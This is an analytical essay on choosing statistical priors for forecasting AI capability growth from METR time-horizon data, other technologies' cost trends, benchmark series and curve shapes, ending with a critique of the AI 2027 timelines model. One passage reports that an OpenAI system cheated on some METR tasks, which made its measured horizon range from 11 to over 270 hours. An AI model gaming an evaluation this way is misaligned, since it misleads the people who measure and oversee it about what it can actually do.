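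If METR had defined its measure as the square root of human time, every growth rate would be half as large, and the measure would have doubled every 8.6 months since 2023, close to the pace of DNA sequencing. With the cube root, the measure would have doubled every 13 months, more slowly than DNA sequencing. The same AI progress would no longer look exceptional.

Switching to the square-root scale doesn't change the date of a forecast that uses no outside evidence, because it halves both the slope of the trend and the number of doublings to the milestone, for example from ten to five. The rates in the reference-class prior stay the same, because they come from technologies measured in dollars. With the normal prior above, the switch therefore shortens the forecast time to the milestone from 18 years to 7.

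In Zhu's index, removing six benchmarks that may have been in AI systems' training data left the ranking of systems almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But under two of the three ways of handling measurement error, it cut the contribution of rising capability roughly in half. People who rank AI systems the same way can therefore differ by a factor of two in their estimates of how fast the systems are improving.

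Human working time is a natural unit for METR's scale, since employers pay for it by the hour, and nobody chose it to make growth look fast. Cost data also have a problem with units. Farmer and Lafond mention television sets, whose quality rose enormously while the data recorded only the price of one set. But even with a natural unit, the forecaster still doesn't know how many doublings of task length to equate with one halving of cost, and without that number the prior is useless for predicting how fast AI capability will grow.

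### Which technologies leave long records

Nagy and colleagues required ten years of data on an unchanged unit, which would exclude a technology that stalled after four years and disappeared from the market. If 5% of exponential trends ended each year, 40% would end within the first decade, and a database of long series could miss most of them. The surviving trends in the database would then look more durable than new trends are.

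Historical records favor technologies that improve, but they also include some that don't. Farmer and Lafond's original 66 technologies include crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by 13% a year. They dropped these and ten others to study improving technologies. Putting all 13 back lowers the median rate only from 0.07 to 0.06, but it restores the possibility of no progress, which a log-normal prior excludes.

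Forecasters study AI because it has recently improved so fast, and technologies picked for that reason tend to slow down later. DNA sequencing improved fastest in Farmer and Lafond's data, which ended around 2013, at a rate of 0.84 a year. Epoch AI's comparison, which runs to 2022, implies a rate of only about 0.64 for the whole period, so progress must have slowed considerably after 2013.

This is a reason to expect some slowing, but forecasts of other technologies haven't been consistently too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond found that progress more than a decade ahead was slightly slower than they predicted. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a test on six energy technologies in which experts and statistical models both tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

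### How far trends wander

The same histories also show how steady trends are. Farmer and Lafond describe progress as a random walk with drift. In the notation used here,

log₂(level next year) = log₂(level this year) + g + shock

where the shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K. Unlike scatter around a fixed line, the shocks accumulate. After an unusually good year, the technology continues from the higher level instead of falling back to the old line.

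To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average change over the last m years and extend it from the latest point. Two kinds of error follow. The shocks in the coming τ years add up to a variance of τK². The estimated growth rate also has a variance of K²/m, and because the forecaster multiplies that rate by τ, it contributes τ²K²/m. K is unknown too, and estimating it from the same m changes adds a further factor:

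average squared error = K̂² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The two terms in the last bracket are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the growth rate contributes more of the error. With five yearly changes, the squared error five years ahead is 2 × (5 + 5) = 20 times K̂², so the typical error is 4.5 times the size of a typical shock, rising to 7.7 times at ten years. With sixteen yearly changes, the ten-year figure falls to 4.3. With three or fewer, the formula gives no finite answer.

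Farmer and Lafond tested this formula on more than 6,000 forecasts, each using six years of cost data to predict costs up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. The shocks were correlated, so good years tended to follow good years. Adding a single parameter for this correlation, the same for all technologies, brought the predicted errors in line with the observed ones.

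Forecast errors also shrank as the record lengthened, up to sixteen changes, the longest record tested in detail. If growth rates often shifted to new values, old data would mislead, and longer records would not have reduced the errors. The shrinking errors are the best evidence in this literature that improvement rates persist, although the selection of long-lived technologies makes that evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

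Their forecast for solar modules shows how a short record increases uncertainty. Over 33 yearly changes, the price had fallen by about 10% a year, with shocks of 15%. From this they calculated a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. If the same averages had come from only five changes, their formula would give a chance of about 19%.

### Using the wandering in an AI forecast

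Technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. Among the five fastest, the ratio of shock size (K) to yearly growth is 0.48 for transistors, 0.55 for hard disks, 0.81 for laser diodes, 0.84 for memory chips and 0.99 for DNA sequencing. Taking the square root of the measure halves both the growth and the shocks, so the ratio stays the same. A forecaster can therefore apply the ratio to time horizons without knowing how task length compares with cost.

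In a random walk, the estimated growth rate depends only on the first and last points. Its standard error, as a share of the rate, is therefore the ratio divided by the square root of the record's length in years. At a ratio of 0.8, the standard error is 80% of the growth rate after one year, 46% after three and 20% after sixteen. Measuring more AI systems within the same period doesn't reduce it.

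In the six-system example, even a low ratio of 0.5 means yearly shocks of 1.7 doublings. The standard error of the growth rate is then 1.7 doublings a year, compared with 0.60 for scatter around a fixed line. This raises the tight prior's weight from 69% to 95% and the loose prior's from 20% to 67%. The forecaster can't tell from the six points which description is right, because the typical deviations from one system to the next are similar, at 0.77 doublings for the random walk and 0.71 for the fixed line.

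A ratio of 0.5 may well be too high for AI, because measurement error alone can explain most of the scatter in time horizons, which leaves less room for genuine shocks. But the change of pace in 2024 is evidence against a lower ratio. At the end of 2023, a forecaster with five years of data would have projected growth of about threefold a year. Growth then rose to about tenfold a year, so after two years the forecast would have been 3.5 doublings too low. For ratios between 0.5 and 1, Farmer and Lafond's formula with correlated shocks gives a typical two-year error of 1.6 to 3.1 doublings. The forecaster's error would therefore have been somewhere between ordinary and fairly unusual for a fast technology, and a forecaster who allowed for this much variation would have had less reason to treat the faster pace as permanent.

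The persistence of improvement rates in other technologies is a reason to expect the same in AI, provided that compute keeps growing exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law nearly always missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Production grew exponentially in almost all of the industries it studied, and under exponential growth the two laws make the same predictions. If production growth slows, only Wright's law predicts slower improvement. The histories contain few such slowdowns, so they give little guidance on how AI progress would respond to the slowdown in compute growth that Whitfill and colleagues project for after 2028.

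A forecaster can base the centre of the prior on compute and algorithms, and the size of the shocks on other technologies. In the six-system example, the input-based prior gave a posterior mean of 2.85 doublings a year when the systems scattered around a fixed line. With random-walk shocks at a ratio of 0.5, the mean falls to 2.0, and the central estimate for 10 doublings rises from 3.5 years to about 5. Even if the growth rate were known to be exactly 3.43 doublings a year, shocks of this size would give the wait for 10 doublings a standard deviation of ten months.

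## Priors from earlier AI benchmark series

Other AI benchmarks are a much closer reference class than transistors or DNA sequencing. They track systems from the same companies, which use the same chips and similar training methods, and forecasters can convert many of them to the time-horizon scale. The drawback is that a prior from one AI benchmark may be based on the same AI systems as the data the forecaster wants to add to it.

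Medical statisticians have the same problem when they use patient data from earlier trials to analyze a new one. Their standard methods are hierarchical models, power priors and robust mixtures.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model treats each benchmark's growth rate as a draw from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution from all the benchmarks together:

gⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

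ĝⱼ ~ Normal(gⱼ, sⱼ²)

Here gⱼ is the true growth rate on benchmark j, ĝⱼ is the fitted slope and sⱼ is its standard error. The mean μ is the typical rate, and τ measures how much the true rates differ between benchmarks. The prior for a new benchmark is centred on the estimate of μ, and its variance is τ² plus the variance of that estimate.

Four series illustrate the method, although they cover different periods. METR's long-run doubling time is seven months. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found a doubling time of about six months using several benchmarks. Time horizons estimated from WeirdML, a machine learning coding benchmark, have doubled about every five months, and the ECI conversion given earlier implies a doubling about every four. These rates are 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.9 doublings a year, with a mean of 2.25 and a variance of 0.27. If each rate has a standard error of 0.3,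 measurement error accounts for 0.09 of that variance, so τ is √0.18, or 0.42. The prior for a new series then has a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 0.50. In the six-system example, this prior gets 59% of the weight, and the posterior mean is 2.73 doublings a year.

Four series provide very little information about τ, and its 95% interval runs from zero to about 1.9. At the lower end the prior would get 94% of the weight, and at the upper end 7%. A forecaster with so few benchmarks therefore needs a prior for τ as well, and how much the benchmarks influence one another depends largely on that prior.

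### Power priors

With a single older series there is no spread to estimate. A power prior instead raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

p(g | old data) ∝ p(old data | g)^a × p₀(g)

where p₀ is the prior before any data, often a flat one. At a = 1 the old data count in full, and at a = 0 they don't count at all. For a bell-shaped likelihood, the power simply multiplies the precision, so a = 0.5 counts the old series as if it had half as much information.

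Suppose an old series has a slope of 1.71 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.16, about the precision of METR's long-run estimate. Combining this slope with the data from the six systems gives the following results for a milestone 10 doublings away.

| Power a | Weight of old series | Posterior mean (doublings per year) | Years to milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 1.83 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.93 | 5.2 |
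| 0.16 | 69% | 2.24 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 41% | 2.72 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 0% | 3.43 | 2.9 |

The row for 0.16 shows the tight prior from earlier sections. Someone who adopts that prior because of METR's long-run trend discards 84% of the information in the trend and may still be giving it too much weight.

The new data can't settle the choice of a. If the forecaster starts with a flat prior on a, whose median is 0.5, the six systems lower the median only to about 0.23, even though the two slopes differ by a factor of two. The hierarchical model offers a better way to choose. If true rates vary between series by τ, the matching power is

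a = s² / (s² + 2τ²)

where s is the standard error of the old slope. The τ of 0.42 from the four series gives a = 0.07. The tight prior's 0.16 corresponds to a τ of only 0.26.

### Robust mixtures

Both methods so far fix the discount before the new slope arrives. A robust mixture lets the discount depend on how well the old series predicts that slope. It combines the informative prior with a vague one:

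p(g) = w × Normal(g₀, s₀²) + (1 − w) × Normal(g₀, v²)

The weight w is the forecaster's probability that the old series is relevant, and v is much larger than s₀. If the new slope is close to g₀, the first component gains probability and the forecast depends heavily on the old series. If the slope is far from g₀, the vague component gets most of the probability.

### Are the series exchangeable?

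All three methods assume that the series are exchangeable once they are on a common scale. Before seeing the data, the forecaster has no reason to expect one series to grow faster than another, and could swap their labels without changing any probabilities. A robust mixture assumes this only with probability w. The series can start at different levels, since only their growth rates go into the prior.

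Time horizons in other domains give the assumption some support. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Liu and colleagues' result is also evidence for this. They pooled METR's tasks with four other benchmarks and estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems solved it. On METR's tasks, estimated difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to a task 2.26 times as long. They used this relationship to infer human times for the other benchmarks, which include real software bugs, security puzzles and office work. Their six-month doubling time is close to METR's seven months, but the agreement is partly built in because they used METR's tasks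 to convert difficulty into human time.

The evidence against exchangeability is stronger for work that nobody can check automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update added more open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI systems by trial and reward far more easily when a program can check the answer, so a forecaster has a reason, before seeing any data, to expect faster growth on coding benchmarks.

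*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with two companies' internal figures. At 80% reliability, horizons converted from the ECI were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps in level would not matter for a growth-rate prior, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. That difference in growth does matter for the prior, although four months is a very short series.

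One remedy is to assume exchangeability only within groups, such as tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them. But each group then has fewer series from which to estimate τ, and the group without checkable answers has hardly any.

The ECI's weak point is its common scale. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that the size of an ECI point comes from a modelling choice. The index assumes that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data fix little more than the order of the AI systems. Converting ECI points to time-horizon doublings at a constant rate also assumes that equal steps on one scale correspond to equal steps on the other. If they don't, steady growth on the ECI can correspond to accelerating or slowing growth in time horizons.

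Lewis also finds that METR's horizons closely follow the plain percentage of tasks a system completes, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about 6 percentage points. The two scales are therefore more alike than their graphs suggest, which makes it easier to convert between them. At that rate, METR's suite has room for only about 17 doublings between 0% and 100%.

### Several benchmarks, one set of AI systems

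The time horizon, the ECI and a mathematics index measure mostly the same systems, because companies release only a few leading ones a year. If one exceptionally strong system happens to arrive early, it raises the end of all three series at once. A speed-up in all three in the same year is therefore weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

If the errors in k fitted slopes have a correlation of ρ, the series are worth

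k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four series and a correlation of 0.7, that is 1.3. Averaging four independent slopes would halve the standard error, while averaging these four reduces it by only 12%.

Shared errors also distort the results of a hierarchical model, because they move all the slopes together and so don't show up in the spread between them. In the illustration with four benchmarks, allowing for a correlation of 0.7 raises the prior's standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.61 and lowers its weight from 59% to 49%. This calculation still assumes that the new series contains none of the old systems. If some systems appear in both the old and new series, the forecaster should remove them from one of the two.

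Joint scales also make the estimate for one system depend on the scores of others. One forecaster inferred the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from their results on other benchmarks, and Opus came out well ahead. Adding Google's published scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the estimated difficulty of two of the benchmarks and moved GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus, although the scores of those two systems had not changed.

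### The acceleration of 2024

The best test of whether the older rates still apply is Epoch AI's report of April 2026. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, predicted the later results, then added one observation and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months. The first fits used only four or five points, so the test resembles forecasting from a short series.

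Three of the four measures had sped up since 2023 compared with a straight line, and the best fit was the separate, steeper line for reasoning systems described earlier. When those systems appeared in 2024, companies also increased reinforcement learning and let systems use more computation per answer, so the test can't show which change was responsible.

WeirdML, which tightly limits attempts and tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so a real change of pace could have gone undetected.

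An independent refit of METR's data allowed the trend line to change slope once. The best fit put the change in early 2024 and made the line nearly eight times as steep afterwards. Stacking, a method that weights statistical models by how well they predict data left out of the fit, gave the bent line 64% of the weight and the straight line the rest. This is mild evidence for a bend, because the two lines fitted almost equally well.

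Early 2024 is also too early for reasoning systems to be the cause, since OpenAI released the first one, o1, that September. The task scale may explain the timing. Nguyen and Fithian showed that horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are unusually easy to lengthen, and leading systems were passing through that range in 2024. But if that were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes. Instead, according to Cotra, horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, faster than before.

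Lewis proposes a different artefact that could affect both METR's series and the ECI. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single steps that take people seconds, while most of the rest are longer software tasks. A long task succeeds only if many steps in a row go right, so a small gain in reliability per step produces a large gain in success. Progress on METR's suite speeds up at about the point where systems finish the short tasks and start on the long ones. The ECI went through a similar change in 2024, when many new reasoning benchmarks appeared. These separate strong systems from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks. The trend on WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such change, stayed straight. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the artefact's effect is hard to separate from that of the real change in training methods that happened at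 the same time.

The artefact's implications for a prior depend on what is being forecast. If it explains the acceleration, AI systems in general may not be improving any faster than in 2023. But future measurements of METR's time horizon will still use long tasks, where the steeper slope applies. Someone forecasting that metric should heavily discount the old growth rate, because it effectively comes from a different benchmark.

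### When the old and new rates disagree

Prior-data conflict means that the data would have been surprising if the prior were right. A simple test compares the gap between the fitted slope and the prior mean with the gap the forecaster should have expected:

z = (ĝ − g₀) / √(s₀² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the new slope. For the tight prior, z is 1.71 / √(0.4² + 0.6²), or 2.4, and the chance of a gap at least this large in either direction is 1.7%. For the loose prior, z is 1.3 and the chance is 20%.

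The test has little power to detect a conflict when data are few. With four systems and the same fitted slope, z for the tight prior would be only 1.4, even though the growth rates would be just as far apart. A high z may mean that the old rate no longer applies or that the forecaster underestimated the scatter. If the scatter is 0.9 doublings instead of 0.5, z falls to 1.5 and the conflict mostly disappears, so it is worth checking the measurements before changing the prior.

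A normal prior keeps its full weight even when it really conflicts with the data. In the six-system example, the posterior mean is 2.24 doublings a year, a rate that both the prior and the data make improbable. The prior gave only a 9% chance of growth at least that fast, and the data alone give only a 2% chance of growth that slow or slower.

Now replace the tight prior with a robust mixture that gives it a weight of 80%. The other 20% goes to a component with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2. Bayes' rule updates the weight according to how well each component predicted the fitted slope:

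new w = w × m₁ / (w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the probability densities that the two components gave to a slope of 3.43. The tight component gave it 0.032 and the vague one 0.136, so the weight of the tight component falls from 80% to 49%. The table shows how the result depends on the fitted slope.

| Fitted slope (doublings per year) | z | New weight of tight component | Posterior mean, mixture | Posterior mean, tight prior alone |
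|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.57 | 1.2 | 86% | 2.05 | 1.98 |
| 3.43 | 2.4 | 49% | 2.78 | 2.24 |
| 4.29 | 3.6 | 4% | 4.01 | 2.51 |
| 5.14 | 4.8 | under 0.1% | 4.86 | 2.78 |

At 3.43, the posterior is a nearly even blend of two forecasts, one of about 2.2 doublings a year and one of about 3.3. Its standard deviation is 0.70, larger than the 0.60 from the data alone, so the disagreement now adds uncertainty. Reaching the milestone 10 doublings away takes 3.8 years, with a 90% interval of 2.5 to 5.5, compared with 3.6 to 5.9 under the tight prior.

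The vague component shouldn't be too wide. With a standard deviation of 10 instead of 2, it would spread most of its probability over absurd growth rates and give little to 3.43. The tight component would then keep 77% of the weight, so widening the vague component out of caution would give the old series more influence. The starting weight also matters, since a forecaster who began with even odds would end with 19% on the tight component.

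### A forecast that leaned on the long-run rate

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a real example of such a disagreement. Its median for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, based on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year plus a small allowance for faster recent growth. In March, Cotra calculated what other growth rates would have implied, starting from a horizon of 5 hours at the beginning of January. Cotra also noticed that the starting point should have been November 24, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The last column uses that date instead.

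| Growth rate | From January 1 | From November 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 212 days (2019–2025) | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Two doublings a year (rule of thumb) | 20 hours | 23 hours |
| Doubling every 118 days (since 2024) | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months (2025 only) | 54 hours | 68 hours |

The rule of thumb alone gives 23 hours when applied from the correct starting date. The allowance for faster growth therefore did little more than offset the dating error. Cotra concluded that data from the previous year would have been a better guide than data from the previous seven.

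The six-system example has the same two rates as this case, with a doubling time of seven months in the prior and 3.5 months in the latest year of data. Applied to Cotra's question, the tight prior gives a median of 28 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 22 and 34. The robust mixture gives a median of 38 hours and a range of 26 to 70. Neither estimate includes measurement error in the starting point. Cotra's own range was 15 to 40 hours, so the mixture would have changed the upper end most.

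Cotra gave up the forecast in March because of the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in early February. Even at the long-run rate, growth from 12 hours in February would reach 35 hours by the end of December. But the estimate is noisy, and the same calculation from the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, gives less than 16 hours.

Later measurements are inconclusive. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust.

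Measured from Claude Opus 4.5 seven months earlier, 11.3 hours corresponds to a doubling every 198 days, slightly faster than the long-run rate, and 71 hours to a doubling every 57 days. The choice of scoring rule for one system can therefore make Cotra's forecast look about right or far too low. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, which should make measurements in this range more reliable.

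### The case for shrinking towards the long-run rate

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt had similar evidence and also chose a compromise, forecasting a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years. This falls between that year's doubling time of 135 days and the historical 210 days. When the rates are expressed in doublings per year, the forecast gives the historical rate 58% of the weight.

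The main argument was that the fast year might reflect a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth at close to the old rate. The data were consistent with this, since a single jump in a short series can look like faster growth. If the six systems had improved at 1.71 doublings a year, a 2.5-fold jump between the third and fourth would be enough to produce a fitted slope of 3.43. Ten further doublings would then take 5.8 years instead of 2.9, because the jump would not happen again.

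ryan_greenblatt also saw reasons to doubt that the sources of recent growth would last. Reinforcement learning might bring diminishing returns when companies apply it to the same underlying system, and pretraining seemed to be helping less than it once had. One reader asked whether the post was reading too much into GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. The post also halved the probability of very short timelines, so shrinking towards the long-run rate had a large effect on its conclusions.

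Growth was then faster than the forecast rate of one doubling every 170 days. On METR's new suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3.5 hours in August 2025. At the forecast rate, leading systems would have reached 12 hours in June 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in February. The forecast implied 7.4 hours for February, which is still inside METR's wide interval for that system. ryan_greenblatt later revised the forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which raises the estimated probability that AI systems will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little below 30%.

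The strongest evidence against a one-time bump is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. As Mowshowitz notes, the comparison period began in March 2024, so it already included the first reasoning systems and whatever jump they caused. But that finding covers only one company, and METR estimated that progress across all developers sped up by a factor of only 1.4.

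## Priors on the shape of the curve

The priors discussed so far mostly concern how fast capabilities grow. A forecaster also needs a prior on whether each doubling will take as long as the one before, less time, or more. For distant milestones, this prior on the trend's shape often matters more than the one on its rate, and a short data series does little to correct it.

In the six-system example, the data do little to change a forecaster's prior on the shape of the curve. Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% chance to steady growth (a curvature c of zero), which reaches 10 doublings in 2.9 years; 40% to accelerating growth (c = 0.5), which takes 2.2 years; and 20% to slowing growth (c = −0.5), which never reaches 10 doublings. If the six points show no curvature, Bayes' rule changes each probability by less than one percentage point. Even if they curve steeply upwards, with a best-fitting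 c of 2, the chance of never reaching 10 doublings falls only from 20% to 15%.

### Four curves through METR's data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested this on the real series. Moss estimated the horizons and the trend together, rather than in METR's two steps, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Like the ECI, the model assigns each AI system an ability. It also assigns each task a difficulty, which rises with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans and includes a random term because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length.

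Moss then modeled ability as a curve over release dates and tried four shapes. On this scale, a straight line means steady exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic speeds up, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling. The table shows when each curve reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. Some forecasters might require the 125-year horizon for fully automated coding.

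| Shape | Parameters | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

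The four curves fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting single observations left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted success rates were almost equally accurate.

The linear trend gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. That uncertainty about the rate accounts for most of the 28-month interval for the 125-year horizon. Switching to the quadratic trend moves the mean date by 31 months, and the saturating curve gives no date. For the one-month horizon, the linear interval is 14 months wide, and switching to the quadratic moves the date by only 10 months. The shape matters more for the later milestone because the curves can diverge over 10.6 more doublings.

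A METR researcher commented that the alternatives to the straight line would probably fit the years before 2024 badly. Moss then added all of METR's older measurements, and the scores differed by even less, at most about 3 points. No single smooth curve followed the bend in the longer series well. The data still gave some evidence about shape, since the fitted power law was faster than exponential.

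Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior, so a forecaster who used this curve would get back the singularity date they had put in, but it would look like a result from METR's data.

Moss did not test how the results depend on the priors, reasoning that there was a lot of data and the priors probably wouldn't matter much. This holds for the tasks and the abilities, which are estimated from nearly 20,000 results (228 tasks, about 14 systems and usually six attempts at each task). But the trend is estimated from only about 14 abilities, one per system. More attempts per task would measure each ability better but wouldn't add points to the trend. So the reasoning doesn't apply to the trend parameters, as the singularity date shows. Moss does write that "your priors rule here" about the choice among the four shapes.

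The shape also affects how much a measurement dispute matters. Moss argued that 80% horizons should describe a random task of a given length instead of a typical one, which makes them about ten times shorter. METR staff replied that their method is already closer to the random-task definition, and that Moss's figures are probably too low because they include the noise in estimated human times. In Moss's results, changing the definition delays the 125-year milestone by 20 months on the linear trend but by only 10 months on the quadratic, because the quadratic trend makes up the lost doublings faster.

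### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support levelling off just as well as continued exponential growth. They suggest that the long exponential came from two technologies. Ordinary language models improved quickly and then flattened, and reasoning arrived in time to keep overall capability rising. On their account, reasoning will flatten too, and progress will stop without another breakthrough of similar size.

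In one model, the time horizon is a product of S-curves, one for each technology. Each S-curve grows exponentially at first, passes an inflection point and approaches a ceiling. If k curves have the same initial growth rate, their product initially grows at k times that rate. Each time a technology passes its inflection point, the product's growth rate drops by one curve's initial rate, until the last curve flattens and growth ends.

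Ge and colleagues fitted several versions to the 15 state-of-the-art systems in METR's old suite, up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. These are the mean squared errors in the horizons:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Product of two S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Product of two splines (flexible curves) | 512 |
| Product of two exponentials | 2,875 |

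This comparison is weak evidence for a plateau. It measures errors on the same systems used to fit the curves, and the S-curves have more parameters than METR's line. It also measures errors in the horizon rather than its logarithm, so the last few systems dominate the score, and a tenfold error for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, barely affects it. The single S-curve minimizes this same error, whereas METR's line minimizes errors in the logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for these reasons, and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

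The paper's inflection dates are specific enough to check. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data put the inflection point far in the future, but the paper's single S-curve puts it on June 6, 2025. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the old suite, so the ceiling can hardly be above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last system in the fit, had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, was 12 hours. The new suite gives longer horizons than the old one, but raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon rose, would bring it only to 7 hours.

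The product of two S-curves has held up better, mainly because it predicts a later slowdown. It puts the inflection point for ordinary language models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on June 6, 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. By then, time horizons were becoming too long for METR's suite to measure reliably. Other measures show no slowdown, and METR's assessment found progress at Anthropic speeding up, as Mowshowitz notes. This is evidence against an inflection in mid-2026, but not against the claim that progress will stop if breakthroughs stop.

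The June 2026 date depends heavily on assumptions because it lies beyond the data and only about seven of the 15 systems use reasoning. Ge and colleagues gave the parameters of each S-curve σ(θ₁ × date + θ₂) independent normal priors with mean zero and standard deviation 10, keeping θ₁ positive. They call these priors weakly informative, but the inflection date is −θ₂/θ₁, so its prior is a Cauchy distribution with a scale of one. Half of the prior probability therefore lies within one unit of time of the date the code counts as zero. As with the flat priors on doubling times, vague priors on the parameters imply a fairly definite prior on another quantity, here the inflection date.

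Epoch AI's test, described earlier, is better designed because it compares forecasts with later measurements. But it gives little information about whether growth will later level off. None of its eight curves has a ceiling, and Epoch AI constrained the curved ones so that they could only speed up. Only the two made of separate straight lines could slow down.

### Shrinking doublings in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the most likely year for human-level AI, though their medians were somewhat later. The accompanying timelines model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, defined as an AI system that can do the work of an AI company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler of the model's two versions, the forecasters extended METR's trend in 80% horizons until it reached a level they thought sufficient for a superhuman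 coder.

The main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each gave roughly 40% to superexponential growth and about as much to exponential growth. For the superexponential case, the code made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T₀, then

time for n doublings = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches 10 × T₀. If T₀ is 4.5 months, the central value, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows how this time depends on the percentage.

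| Each doubling compared with the last | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 72 months | 258 months | Never |
| The same | 45 months | 90 months | Never |
| 5% shorter | 36 months | 58 months | 90 months |
| 10% shorter | 29 months | 40 months | 45 months |
| 15% shorter | 24 months | 29 months | 30 months |

Cutting the time for 20 doublings from 90 months to 40 by changing the rate alone would require a doubling time of 2 months, which is below the forecasters' 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Yet the original code treated the rate as uncertain and the 10% as fixed.

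The definition of the milestone also matters less if each doubling takes less time than the last. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought 10 years, which is 80 times as long. That disagreement shifts the forecast date by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by less than eight months if it shrinks.

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected that the singularity arrives on the same date whatever the current horizon is. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The formula explains why: the change adds 36 doublings, but 46 doublings take less than 45 months, compared with 29 months for 10.

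The forecasters replied that anyone who assumes a much lower starting horizon should also assume a much longer first doubling, because they think doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable. The first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would then take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160. This answers the nanosecond objection, but the singularity date still depends on only two numbers, the current doubling time and the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time. METR's data provide useful evidence about only the first.

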